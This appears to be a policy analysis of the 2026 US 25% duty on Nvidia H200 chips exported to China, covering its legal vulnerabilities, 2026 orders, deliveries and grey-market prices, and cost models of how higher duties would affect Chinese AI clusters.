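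Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the duty does not really adjust imports. Dong notes that the proclamation describes dependence on foreign chips as a problem but exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use. Trade figures support the point about exemptions. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. The chips that do owe the duty are imported largely because the government requires them to be tested in the United States. The objection, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, is that the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

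Defenders can answer that the duty might apply to some chips for American use, such as those for a smaller data centre that fits none of the exemptions. They can also say that vendors would owe nothing on chips made in the United States and exported to China, so the duty gives them a reason to manufacture in the United States. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, though the Congressional Research Service thinks a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened that deference.

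The duty may also violate the Export Control Reform Act, which bans fees "in connection with" licence applications. Dong argues that the duty is in substance such a fee, collected at customs instead of the licensing office. The administration's defenders can reply that the duty arises under a different statute and does not match the licences exactly. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court appears to have interpreted the ban. Its broad wording favours Dong's argument, especially since Trump publicly made the payment a condition of the sales.

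The Constitution's ban on export taxes, the Export Clause, is the hardest obstacle for the proposal as a whole. The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes, because these taxes burdened exporting itself. It has allowed general taxes that happen to affect exporters, as well as fees that match the cost of a government service. A charge of 25% of a chip's value does not look like payment for a service. The government's better argument is that the tax applies on entry and would not apply to exports of American-made chips. Dong notes that routing the chips through the United States strengthens the constitutional objection. Some cases suggest that the clause protects only goods shipped from American soil, so it would cover an H200 leaving an American laboratory but not an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China.

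Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees or expand Section 232, but it cannot override the Export Clause, which prohibits taxes on exports but not export bans. An openly declared export duty therefore has a weaker legal basis in the United States than a ban.

### Why the companies that pay have little reason to sue

A company that defeated the duty in court could lose its licences, because the government could go back to refusing them. Suppose an H200 sells for $27,000, costs $7,560 to make, and Nvidia bears the whole duty. Nvidia then earns $12,690 per chip, compared with $19,440 without the duty. Leaving aside legal costs, a lawsuit that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if Nvidia saw at least a 65% chance of keeping its licences afterwards. The amount at stake was also small in the duty's first months. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of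 the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

With a duty of 60%, however, Nvidia would earn only $3,240 per chip, and suing would be worthwhile if it had a 17% chance of keeping its licences. At about 72%, as with new H20s, it would have no profit left to lose. A duty high enough to deter sales would give the vendor a motive to challenge it, unless the vendor could pass most of the cost on to buyers. Dong expects Chinese buyers to pay an extra 15% or 25% to get the chips, but they too would have more reason to object at 100%.

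Other parties might sue, but they would first have to show that the duty harmed them and that a ruling could help. Dong names rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that rent computing to Chinese customers, American chip buyers facing shortages, and states that lose corporate tax revenue. The rivals could argue that the government would not have issued the licences without the payments. A court could doubt this, since striking down only the duty might leave Huawei competing with cheaper H200s. The states avoid that problem because they would claim losses from the duty reducing Nvidia's taxable profit, but their case depends on Nvidia bearing some of the cost.

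Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing the ban on licence fees. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service listed no ruling on the duty itself when it reviewed the dispute on March 23, 2026.

### Bills and possible changes to the duty

Congress could restrict the exports directly. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licences for certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. Without that approval, the chips could not be sold legally, so no duty would be collected. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Chip Security Act, also before Congress that month,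 would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, which would help enforce either a duty or a ban.

The duty was still 25% in late August 2026. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data-centre chip market by July 1 but had not published one by August 27, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that the administration was considering wider chip tariffs and an end to the data-centre exemption. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

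Ending the data-centre exemption would help the government in court, because the duty would then look more like an ordinary import tariff. But ending it would also raise the cost of an American cluster while leaving the cost of a Chinese one unchanged, so the duty would no longer put Chinese buyers at a particular disadvantage. If Lutnick's exemption covered Nvidia or TSMC without excluding chips for re-export, H200s bound for China might owe no duty.

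## H200 orders, prices and deliveries in 2026

The H200 sales of 2026 are a partial test of whether a 25% duty deters Chinese buyers, and it does not seem to have deterred many. Chinese companies ordered far more H200s than Nvidia had in stock, and by October resellers in mainland China were asking several times the licensed price. However, few chips arrived, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

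### Orders for 2 million chips

Within weeks of Trump's announcement in December 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to a Reuters report that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried in January 2026. That comes to about $54 billion. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 of the chips and asked TSMC to make more. Reuters expected the extra production to begin in the second quarter.

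The 2 million figure probably overstates what the companies wanted. With about one chip in stock for every three on order, a buyer who expects a proportional share has to order three times as many as it needs. It is unclear whether the $27,000 included the duty. If Nvidia declared a value of $27,000 and added the full 25% on top, each chip would cost $33,750. If Nvidia absorbed the duty, buyers faced a price of $27,000, and their orders are not evidence of how they would react to a higher one.

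Nvidia also set unusually strict terms. Chinese customers had to pay the full price when they ordered and could not cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. In special cases, a customer could offer commercial insurance or collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had sometimes accepted only a deposit from Chinese customers, but it did not know whether the Chinese government would allow H200 imports, and the new terms moved that risk to the buyer.

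This kind of risk works much like a price increase. If a buyer sees a one-in-five chance that a prepaid chip will never reach it, it expects to receive four chips for every five it pays for, so each usable chip costs $27,000 ÷ 0.8 = $33,750. A 25% duty would raise the price by the same amount if Nvidia passed it on in full. The loss might be smaller, because the buyer could use or resell a stranded chip outside mainland China. It is unknown how many of the 2 million orders remained in place under these terms.

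### Approval from two governments

An H200 bound for China needs an American export licence and a Chinese import permit, and the American licences came first. By May 2026 the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips. For ten buyers, that would total 1 million chips, about what McGuire had calculated from the volume cap.

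The Chinese government was much slower. In early January it asked some companies to pause their orders while officials decided how many domestic chips each buyer would have to purchase alongside its H200s. Huang did not expect a formal announcement of approval and told reporters that purchase orders would show that customers had permission. Reuters had expected the first chips to arrive before the Lunar New Year in mid-February.

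The H200s did not arrive in any number for another six months. Every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries remained negligible. Quaggin reported that Kessler's remark to Congress that month about a "very small quantity" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

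Chinese officials then began to ration the chips by use. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities for training models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. The policy reserves much of the market for domestic chipmakers but allows some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. A government trying to prevent large clusters is also mainly concerned about training, so the Chinese permits favoured the use that a deterrent duty would target.

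The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep the rest of their American allowance outside the mainland, and regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, and use them there. Hong Kong has too few data centres for many H200s, and there were concerns about its power supply, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong summary of the Financial Times report. In the same month, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again, though each purchase still needed the planning agency's approval.

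### The Hong Kong stock and the November halt

By early November several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities by indirect routes. About 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong, pending the Chinese government's approval of large-scale imports.

Nvidia gave the first official figure for its sales on November 17, when Colette Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's August outlook for that quarter (Nvidia, 2026) had assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The sales were about 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

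At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. This conversion is rough because the Hopper generation includes other chips and Nvidia did not give unit numbers or an average price.

| Measure | H200 chips |
|---|---:|
| Chinese orders by January | more than 2,000,000 |
| Nvidia's stock in January | about 700,000 |
| Ten American allowances of up to 100,000 each | up to 1,000,000 |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
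| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | about 20,000 |
| Sales in the quarter to October 25, at $27,000 each | about 89,000 |
| Stock in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |

None of the reports reconciles the $2.4 billion with the Hong Kong stock. The sales figure fits the mainland deliveries fairly well, since nine companies with 10,000 chips each would account for it, but Reuters said only "several" companies. At the same price, the Hong Kong chips would be worth about $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sold. They may be largely the same chips that the Financial Times reported on in August, when it said Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. Even if customers had paid in advance, the chips could still be missing from the sales figure, because companies normally record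 revenue when they hand over the goods.

It is also unclear how the chips travelled. If Kessler's account in July was right, nearly all of them reached Hong Kong in the following four months. If they were shipped under American licences, they should have passed through a laboratory in the United States, and their importers should have owed the duty. At a declared value of $27,000 per chip, the duty on 600,000 chips would be $4.05 billion. No public figure shows whether anyone paid it. On the $2.4 billion of recorded sales, the duty would be $600 million if importers declared the final sale price, and about $170 million if they declared the estimated manufacturing cost.

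Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so it cannot count as evidence that the duty worked or failed.

### What buyers paid on the mainland

Prices in mainland China show what some buyers would pay for chips they could not get through the licensed channel. On October 21 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) could not confirm that the supplier had delivered the cards or where they came from. By the end of October a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. That was about three times the price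 a year earlier.

These prices are well above the cost of a licensed chip, even with the full duty added. The comparison uses a rate of about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by the currency conversions in AsiaOne's November reports.

| Price | Yuan per chip | Dollars per chip | Compared with $33,750 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Licensed chip without duty | – | $27,000 | 0.8 times |
| Licensed chip with the full 25% duty | – | $33,750 | 1.0 |
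| University purchase, October 2026 | 437,350 | $67,300 | 2.0 times |
| Server quote divided by eight, October 2026 | 750,000 | $115,400 | 3.4 times |
| Server price divided by eight, a year earlier | about 250,000 | $38,500 | 1.1 times |

The comparison is rough. The server prices also cover processors, memory, networking and a case. If those parts cost $60,000, the figure used earlier for an eight-chip server, the October quote still leaves about $108,000 per H200. The university's cards are a plug-in version, while eight-chip servers normally use a faster module. Both mainland prices probably include Chinese sales tax and a reseller's margin. But even if tax and margin made up a fifth of the university's price, the remaining $53,800 would cover a $27,000 chip and a 99% duty.

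The rise over the year is more surprising, because the H200 tripled in price even though it became legal to export to China. In October 2025 the United States barred those exports, so the earlier price was for a smuggled or resold chip. The duty can explain very little of the increase, since it adds at most $6,750 to a licensed chip and the price rose by about $77,000. Chinese demand for AI computing had grown, and with few approved imports, companies turned to intermediaries and bid up the price of the chips already on the market.

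Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with banned Blackwell chips. If that server held eight B300s, each with 3.54 times the H200's peak speed, the buyer would pay about 5.6 million yuan for the peak performance of one H200 server. The Blackwell server and the resold H200 server, both illegal or semi-legal, would then cost about the same per unit of computing, which suggests that resellers price the H200 against other chips that Chinese buyers can get unofficially rather than against the licensed price.

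### The duty, the import permits and the licences

The gap between mainland prices and the licensed price of $33,750 is the best evidence that the duty did not hold deliveries down. Resellers charged twice the licensed price, and buyers willing to pay that much would have ordered from Nvidia instead unless something prevented them.

The Hong Kong stock supports the same conclusion. The duty is due when a chip enters the United States, so by the time the chip reaches Hong Kong, someone has either paid the duty or avoided it, and moving the chip to the mainland adds no further duty. High mainland prices gave the owners of 600,000 chips a strong reason to move them across the border, and Reuters's sources said that the missing step was Chinese approval.

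Chinese import policy was therefore the main cause of low deliveries from at least the summer. The Chinese government in effect set a quota, and removing the 25% duty would not have increased the number of permits.

The American licences probably mattered more in the first months of the year. No company could legally receive a chip without one, and the outside tests and customer checks may have delayed shipments further, though there is no measure of how long they took. After May the licences do little to explain the total number of chips delivered, because the approved companies could together buy many times more than they received. But the licences still affected which buyers got chips. A blacklisted university had little prospect of a licensed purchase at $27,000, so its willingness to pay $67,300 partly reflects American restrictions that would remain under any duty.

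The duty may still have led some companies to order fewer chips, or to decide against an H200 that also required an advance payment and a permit they might not get. The sales figures are not enough to distinguish a small deterrent effect from none, because in 2026 the rate stayed at 25% while the two governments changed their approvals.

### Rates far above 25%

The mainland prices do not show that large buyers would accept a duty of 100% or 150%. The university's price per card is about 150% above $27,000, but it bought only two cards, for about $135,000 in total. A company paying that price for 100,000 chips would spend $6.7 billion instead of $2.7 billion, and would have far more reason to consider Huawei's chips or renting computing power abroad.

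The prices are also weak evidence of how many chips companies would order at $67,300 if supply were plentiful, because when chips are scarce they go to the buyers willing to pay the most. At the other end of the range, companies ordered perhaps 2 million chips in early 2026 at $27,000, or at $33,750 if they expected to pay the duty. The year's evidence doesn't show how many they would have wanted at $54,000, the price if a 100% duty were fully passed on to buyers.

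The largest companies could have afforded a cluster of 100,000 H200s even with a 100% duty, though they might have judged it a bad use of the money. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That sum would buy about 1 million H200s at $33,750 each, or nearly 650,000 at $54,000.

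The same orders included RTX cards, a legal alternative that the three companies were prepared to buy by the million at about $11,700 each. A very high duty on the H200 alone would make such cards more attractive, and some of the demand might shift to them.

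## What a cluster of 100,000 H200 chips would cost under different duties

The H200 sales of 2026 all took place under a 25% duty, so the effect of a higher rate can only be calculated. At current prices, a cluster of 100,000 H200s in China would cost about $6.5 billion without a duty. A 25% duty would add about 10% to that if Nvidia passed it on in full, and a duty of about 240% would double it. Many buyers would switch to alternatives at a much lower rate. Some alternatives, such as renting newer chips abroad, can be cheaper than duty-free H200s.

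### The cluster before the duty

At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s would cost $2.7 billion. According to the Financial Times, each licensed buyer could order at most 100,000, though Spheron, a cloud-computing vendor, puts the limit at 75,000.

The chips normally come eight to a server, which also needs ordinary processors, memory, storage and power supplies. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that, for three earlier Nvidia chips, a complete server cost on average 1.64 times as much as its eight chips. At that ratio, an H200 server costs about $354,000, and the cluster's 12,500 servers cost $4.4 billion. The parts other than the chips would then cost $138,000 per server, more than twice the $60,000 in the earlier examples. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes a higher price of $450,000 for Nvidia's own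 H200 server, within a range of $322,500 to $500,000.

Cottier and colleagues attribute 19% of hardware costs to the network between servers, which would be about $1 billion here. This is one of the less certain items, because ChinaTalk's count of switches and cables comes to only about $230 million for a cluster of this size.

The cost of the building depends mostly on how much power the site needs. ChinaTalk estimates that an H200 server and its share of the network use about 10.6 kilowatts. With storage, other processors and cooling, the whole site would need about 169 megawatts. Construction in China costs around $6 million per megawatt, so the building and its electrical equipment would also cost about $1 billion.

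| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 H200 chips | $2.70 billion | 41.8% |
| Rest of the servers | $1.73 billion | 26.7% |
| Network between servers | $1.02 billion | 15.8% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $1.02 billion | 15.7% |
| Total | $6.46 billion | 100% |

ChinaTalk's range of server prices and its lower network cost would put the total between $5.3 billion and $7.5 billion. The chips would make up 51% of the lower total and 36% of the higher one. An American benchmark, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, puts the up-front cost of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion. At that rate, this cluster, whose equipment would draw about 153 megawatts, would cost $5.8 billion, which is within the range.

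Running costs add little to the total. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and 60% average use, electricity would cost about $53 million a year. To make purchases comparable with running costs, Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts them into an annual charge for wear and the cost of capital, about 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. With those rates and roughly $50 million for staff, maintenance and other expenses, the cluster costs $1.54 billion a year, and chips still make up 42% of it.

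### What each rate adds

As before, the rise in total cost is the taxed share of the cost × the pass-through × the duty rate. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training leading models, and the rest of the server 29%. With full pass-through, a 25% duty would add 11% to that cost if it applied only to chips and 18% if it applied to whole servers. The duty would have to be 227% on chips or 137% on servers to double the cost.

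Those shares come from AI models released before 2024 and exclude the cost of the building. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a later estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that chips account for 39% of the up-front cost of a new data centre. Epoch AI's 2026 cost model gives a share for servers but not for chips alone.

| Cost breakdown | Taxed share: chips / servers | Rise from a 25% duty | Duty that doubles the cost |
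|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 44% / 73% | 11% / 18% | 227% / 137% |
| Bernstein, 2025 (racks with their network) | 39% / 58% | 10% / 14% | 256% / 174% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | – / 60% | – / 15% | – / 167% |
| H200 cluster in China | 42% / 69% | 10% / 17% | 239% / 146% |

The duty has a slightly smaller effect in the newer breakdowns, mainly because they also count the building and its power equipment. Whether the duty applies to chips or whole servers matters more than which breakdown is used. The current American duty covers whole servers, but an importer can avoid the higher charge by bringing in the chips separately and assembling the servers in China.

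| Duty | Cluster cost if chips pay | Cluster cost if whole servers pay | Rise with the 2024 shares |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | $7.1 billion (+10%) | $7.6 billion (+17%) | 11% / 18% |
| 100% | $9.2 billion (+42%) | $10.9 billion (+69%) | 44% / 73% |
| 200% | $11.9 billion (+84%) | $15.3 billion (+137%) | 88% / 146% |
| 400% | $17.3 billion (+167%) | $24.2 billion (+274%) | 176% / 292% |

These figures assume that the importer declares the full $27,000 and that the buyer bears the whole duty.

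Nvidia's profit margin is large enough for it to absorb much of a duty instead of passing it all on to the buyer. Under a 100% duty, Nvidia could cut its own price to $13,500, so that the buyer still paid $27,000. If an H200 costs $7,560 to make, as estimated earlier, Nvidia would still earn almost $6,000 on each chip. It could keep the buyer's price at $27,000 without selling at a loss unless the duty exceeded 257%. At 400%, Nvidia could sell at cost for $37,800 including the duty, which would raise the price of the cluster by only 17%. Nvidia has little reason to cut its price that far while other customers are waiting for chips, but it might if it had spare capacity and feared losing the Chinese market to Huawei.

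### Matching 100,000 H200s with other chips

The break-even duty depends on how many chips of another type would be needed to do the same work. The B300 has 3.54 times the H200's peak performance by the measure in the export rules, but that figure counts arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 does not support. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, where the gap is smaller. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and that each chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. By those figures, a Blackwell chip equals about 2.4 H200s and a 910C about 0.79.

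Memory speed gives another ranking. ChinaTalk assumes that a chip in a large training run performs about 200 operations for each byte it reads from memory. At that ratio, memory speed limits how fast the H200, the Blackwell system and the Huawei system can run, so a B300 equals 1.67 H200s and a 910C equals 0.67.

The table below uses both measures. For purchased chips, the break-even duty is the cost of an equivalent cluster minus $6.46 billion, divided by the $2.7 billion value of the H200s. For rented chips, the same calculation uses annual costs. The figures assume the duty applies only to chips and buyers bear it in full. "Below 0" means the alternative costs less than H200s even without a duty.

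| Alternative | Chips needed: arithmetic / memory | Break-even duty: arithmetic | Break-even duty: memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei Ascend 910C, September 2026 | 126,000 / 150,000 | below 0 | about 0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | 198,000 / 120,000 | 317% | 99% |
| Diverted B300, late 2025 | 42,000 / 60,000 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Diverted B300, April 2026 | 42,000 / 60,000 | 29% | 114% |
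| Diverted Blackwell, October 2026 quote | 42,000 / 60,000 | 430% | 690% |
| B300 rented in China, April 2026 | 42,000 / 60,000 | 24% | 139% |
| Blackwell rented abroad at 1.5 times the owner's cost | 42,000 / 60,000 | below 0 | about 0 |
| Blackwell rented abroad at twice the owner's cost | 42,000 / 60,000 | below 0 | 79% |

The September and October figures use 6.5 yuan to the dollar, as before. The earlier Blackwell figures use 7 yuan, which matches the conversions in press reports from April.

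#### Huawei's chips

The result for the 910C is surprising, since Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s when they could have bought Huawei's chip for less. A 910C card cost more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,900) in September, up from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which cites Reuters. ChinaTalk puts a complete 384-chip system at $8 million, and the rise in card prices brings that to about $9.2 million. Between 330 and 390 of these systems would match the H200 cluster on paper. Even with a larger building and $1 billion for the network between systems, the total is $5.6 billion to $6.4 billion.

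The 910C cluster would need a site of roughly 250 to 300 megawatts instead of the H200 cluster's 169, but power is not a large obstacle. At Chinese electricity prices, the extra power would cost at most about $40 million a year, and the table already includes the cost of the bigger building. An existing Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia also uses more power per unit of computing than the H200 cluster, by about 37%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its equipment.

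Software is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If a 910C did only half as much useful work as an H200, a buyer would need 200,000 of them and the break-even duty would be about 65%. The 910C's price is also uncertain. A comparison from the Institute for Progress implies that it cost almost $30,000 in 2025. At that price, the break-even duty would be about 70% if the chips are compared by memory speed.

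Supply may matter more than either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026 using stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and expects the stockpile to run out that year. A cluster of 150,000 would take more than a third of that output.

Its successor for training, the 950DT, costs much more. Huawei has quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $38,500) per card. The chip has half the H200's 8-bit speed and five-sixths of its memory speed. The break-even estimate assumes that each 950DT needs as much supporting equipment and power as an H200. Epoch AI had earlier assumed a price of $20,000, which would reduce the break-even duty to between 17% and 182%.

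DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. At the September price, the cards alone would cost about $6.2 billion. They would match 81,000 H200s in arithmetic and 133,000 in memory speed, so DeepSeek would pay between $46,000 and $76,000 for the equivalent of one H200. Counting only the cards, that is equivalent to a duty of 71% to 181% on the H200. DeepSeek intends to use the chips mainly for inference, where memory speed matters most, so 71% is the better estimate. The order would also take up half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

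A duty of 100% could therefore push a buyer towards Huawei, but it would not give Huawei more chips to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. For now, that shortage would be a bigger obstacle than price to replacing a taxed H200 cluster with a domestic one. It will not stop every large project, however. Meituan, a Chinese internet company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

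#### Diverted and rented Blackwell chips

The price of diverted chips has changed too quickly for any fixed duty to have tracked it. A server with eight B300s cost about $1 million in China in April 2026, against $550,000 in the United States, according to Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. In late 2025, the Chinese price was about 4 million yuan, or $570,000. The Next Web (2026) attributes the increase to strong demand, tighter enforcement and the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker. By October 2026, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

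The break-even duty rose with those prices. In late 2025 diverted B300s were a better buy than untaxed H200s, so even a small duty would have encouraged smuggling. At the October quote, a duty of 400% would still have left the H200 cheaper. Better enforcement of the ban on Blackwell chips thus raises the duty a government can charge on the H200. The October figure is only an asking price in a thin market, though, and buying 5,200 servers would likely raise it further. The estimates also assume that the network and building would cost $2 billion, the same as for an H200 cluster.

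Renting is the more serious alternative. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit* cites rents in China of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract. Renting enough servers to match the H200 cluster would cost $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion a year, if the rent includes power and space. The H200 cluster costs $1.54 billion a year without a duty, and each 100 percentage points of duty adds about $650 million.

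Computing abroad could be much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an American data centre with Blackwell chips costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, and ChinaTalk says a rack of 72 such chips draws 145 kilowatts. On those figures, the equivalent of 100,000 H200s would cost the data centre's owner $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. A Chinese developer could pay the owner 50% more and still spend no more than it would on untaxed H200s at home. No duty on the H200 can deter this developer unless the government also restricts renting chips abroad, as the United States did in November 2026.

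### Three kinds of buyer

A price that makes a cluster unprofitable for one buyer may only lead another to build a smaller one. The table below shows how a duty on chips would affect three buyers: a cloud firm that rents out computing, a laboratory with a fixed budget of $6.46 billion, and a state-backed project that needs all 100,000 chips.

| Duty | Cloud firm: cost per chip-hour | Laboratory: chips it can afford | State project: extra cost |
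|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $1.76 | 100,000 | – |
| 25% | $1.94 | 90,500 | $0.7 billion |
| 100% | $2.50 | 70,500 | $2.7 billion |
| 200% | $3.24 | 54,500 | $5.4 billion |
| 400% | $4.72 | 37,400 | $10.8 billion |

The cloud firm has the clearest limit, because it would drop the project once rent no longer covered its costs. In April, B300 capacity equivalent to one H200 rented for $1.94 to $2.79 per hour. A firm charging those rents on full-time contracts would start to lose money at a duty between 24% and 139%. Idle chips would hurt it more than the current duty does. If customers paid by the hour and used the chips only 60% of the time, each paid hour would cost the firm $2.93 even with no duty.

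But the duty also raises rents, because if every firm that imports H200s pays it, the supply of computing shrinks and the remaining firms can charge more. Shortages unrelated to the duty raise rents too. If Chinese rents had risen as fast as Blackwell server prices between April and October, the H200 equivalent would rent for more than $5.50 an hour, and the cloud firm would make a profit even with a 400% duty.

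The laboratory does not have to earn back the cost of each chip, so no duty rate makes its cluster unprofitable in the same sense. It buys as many chips as its budget allows. With a 100% duty, the same budget buys about 70,500 chips instead of 100,000. That is still a very large cluster, but a training run that would have taken 100 days takes 142 if the work divides evenly.

The laboratory can also move money from other parts of its budget. For four well-known models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues found that computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of the full cost of development, and researchers and engineers 29% to 49%. A 100% duty raises the cost of the H200 hardware, excluding the building, by half, so it would raise the cost of developing a model by about 23% to 32%.

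The cluster's cost can also be spread over more than one model. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run accounted for only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. On the H200 cluster, a 100-day run would account for about $420 million of the annual cost, and a 100% duty would add $180 million to that.

A state-backed project will buy the cluster if the result is worth more to it than the cluster costs. If a government values the result at $20 billion and has no alternative, only a duty above 500% would deter it. The exporting government cannot observe that value, and officials in the buying country have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. In practice, such a project would switch to another chip or rent computing before the duty reached that level. A state that wants to support its own chipmakers may switch at a duty below the break-even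 level, because it values a domestic cluster for more than its computing power.

As with any uniform price increase, the buyers who most concern the exporting government are the last to stop buying. The cloud firm, which may serve thousands of small customers, stops well before the state-backed project.

### The duty as a delay

A buyer who finds the cluster too expensive can also wait until computing becomes cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years). The slower trend from Del Sozzo and colleagues gives a doubling time of about two years.

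If the rest of the cluster improves at the same pace as the chips, a duty that doubles the cluster's cost delays the buyer by 1.7 years. In general, the delay in years is ln(1 + *r*) ÷ ln(1.49), where *r* is the fractional rise in the cluster's cost. A 100% duty on chips raises that cost by 42% and delays the buyer by about ten months.

Better training methods shorten the wait by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that this amount halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says a tenfold annual gain is possible but stresses that all such estimates are very uncertain.

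| Duty on chips | Delay from hardware progress alone | With software gains of 3 times a year | With software gains of 10 times a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 100% | 10 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 200% | 18 months | 4.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 400% | 30 months | 7.9 months | 4.4 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates much faster algorithmic progress for developers reproducing abilities others have already reached. At that rate, even doubling their costs would delay them by only about two months.

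Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s by activating only part of the model for each input, using 16-bit numbers and dividing the training data among many chips, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). Competitors can use the same methods, so software gains help a taxed laboratory reach a fixed level of ability sooner but do not close its gap with a laboratory that has twice the computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the computing used to train leading models doubles every 5.2 months, so a developer with half as much is about five months behind on that measure.

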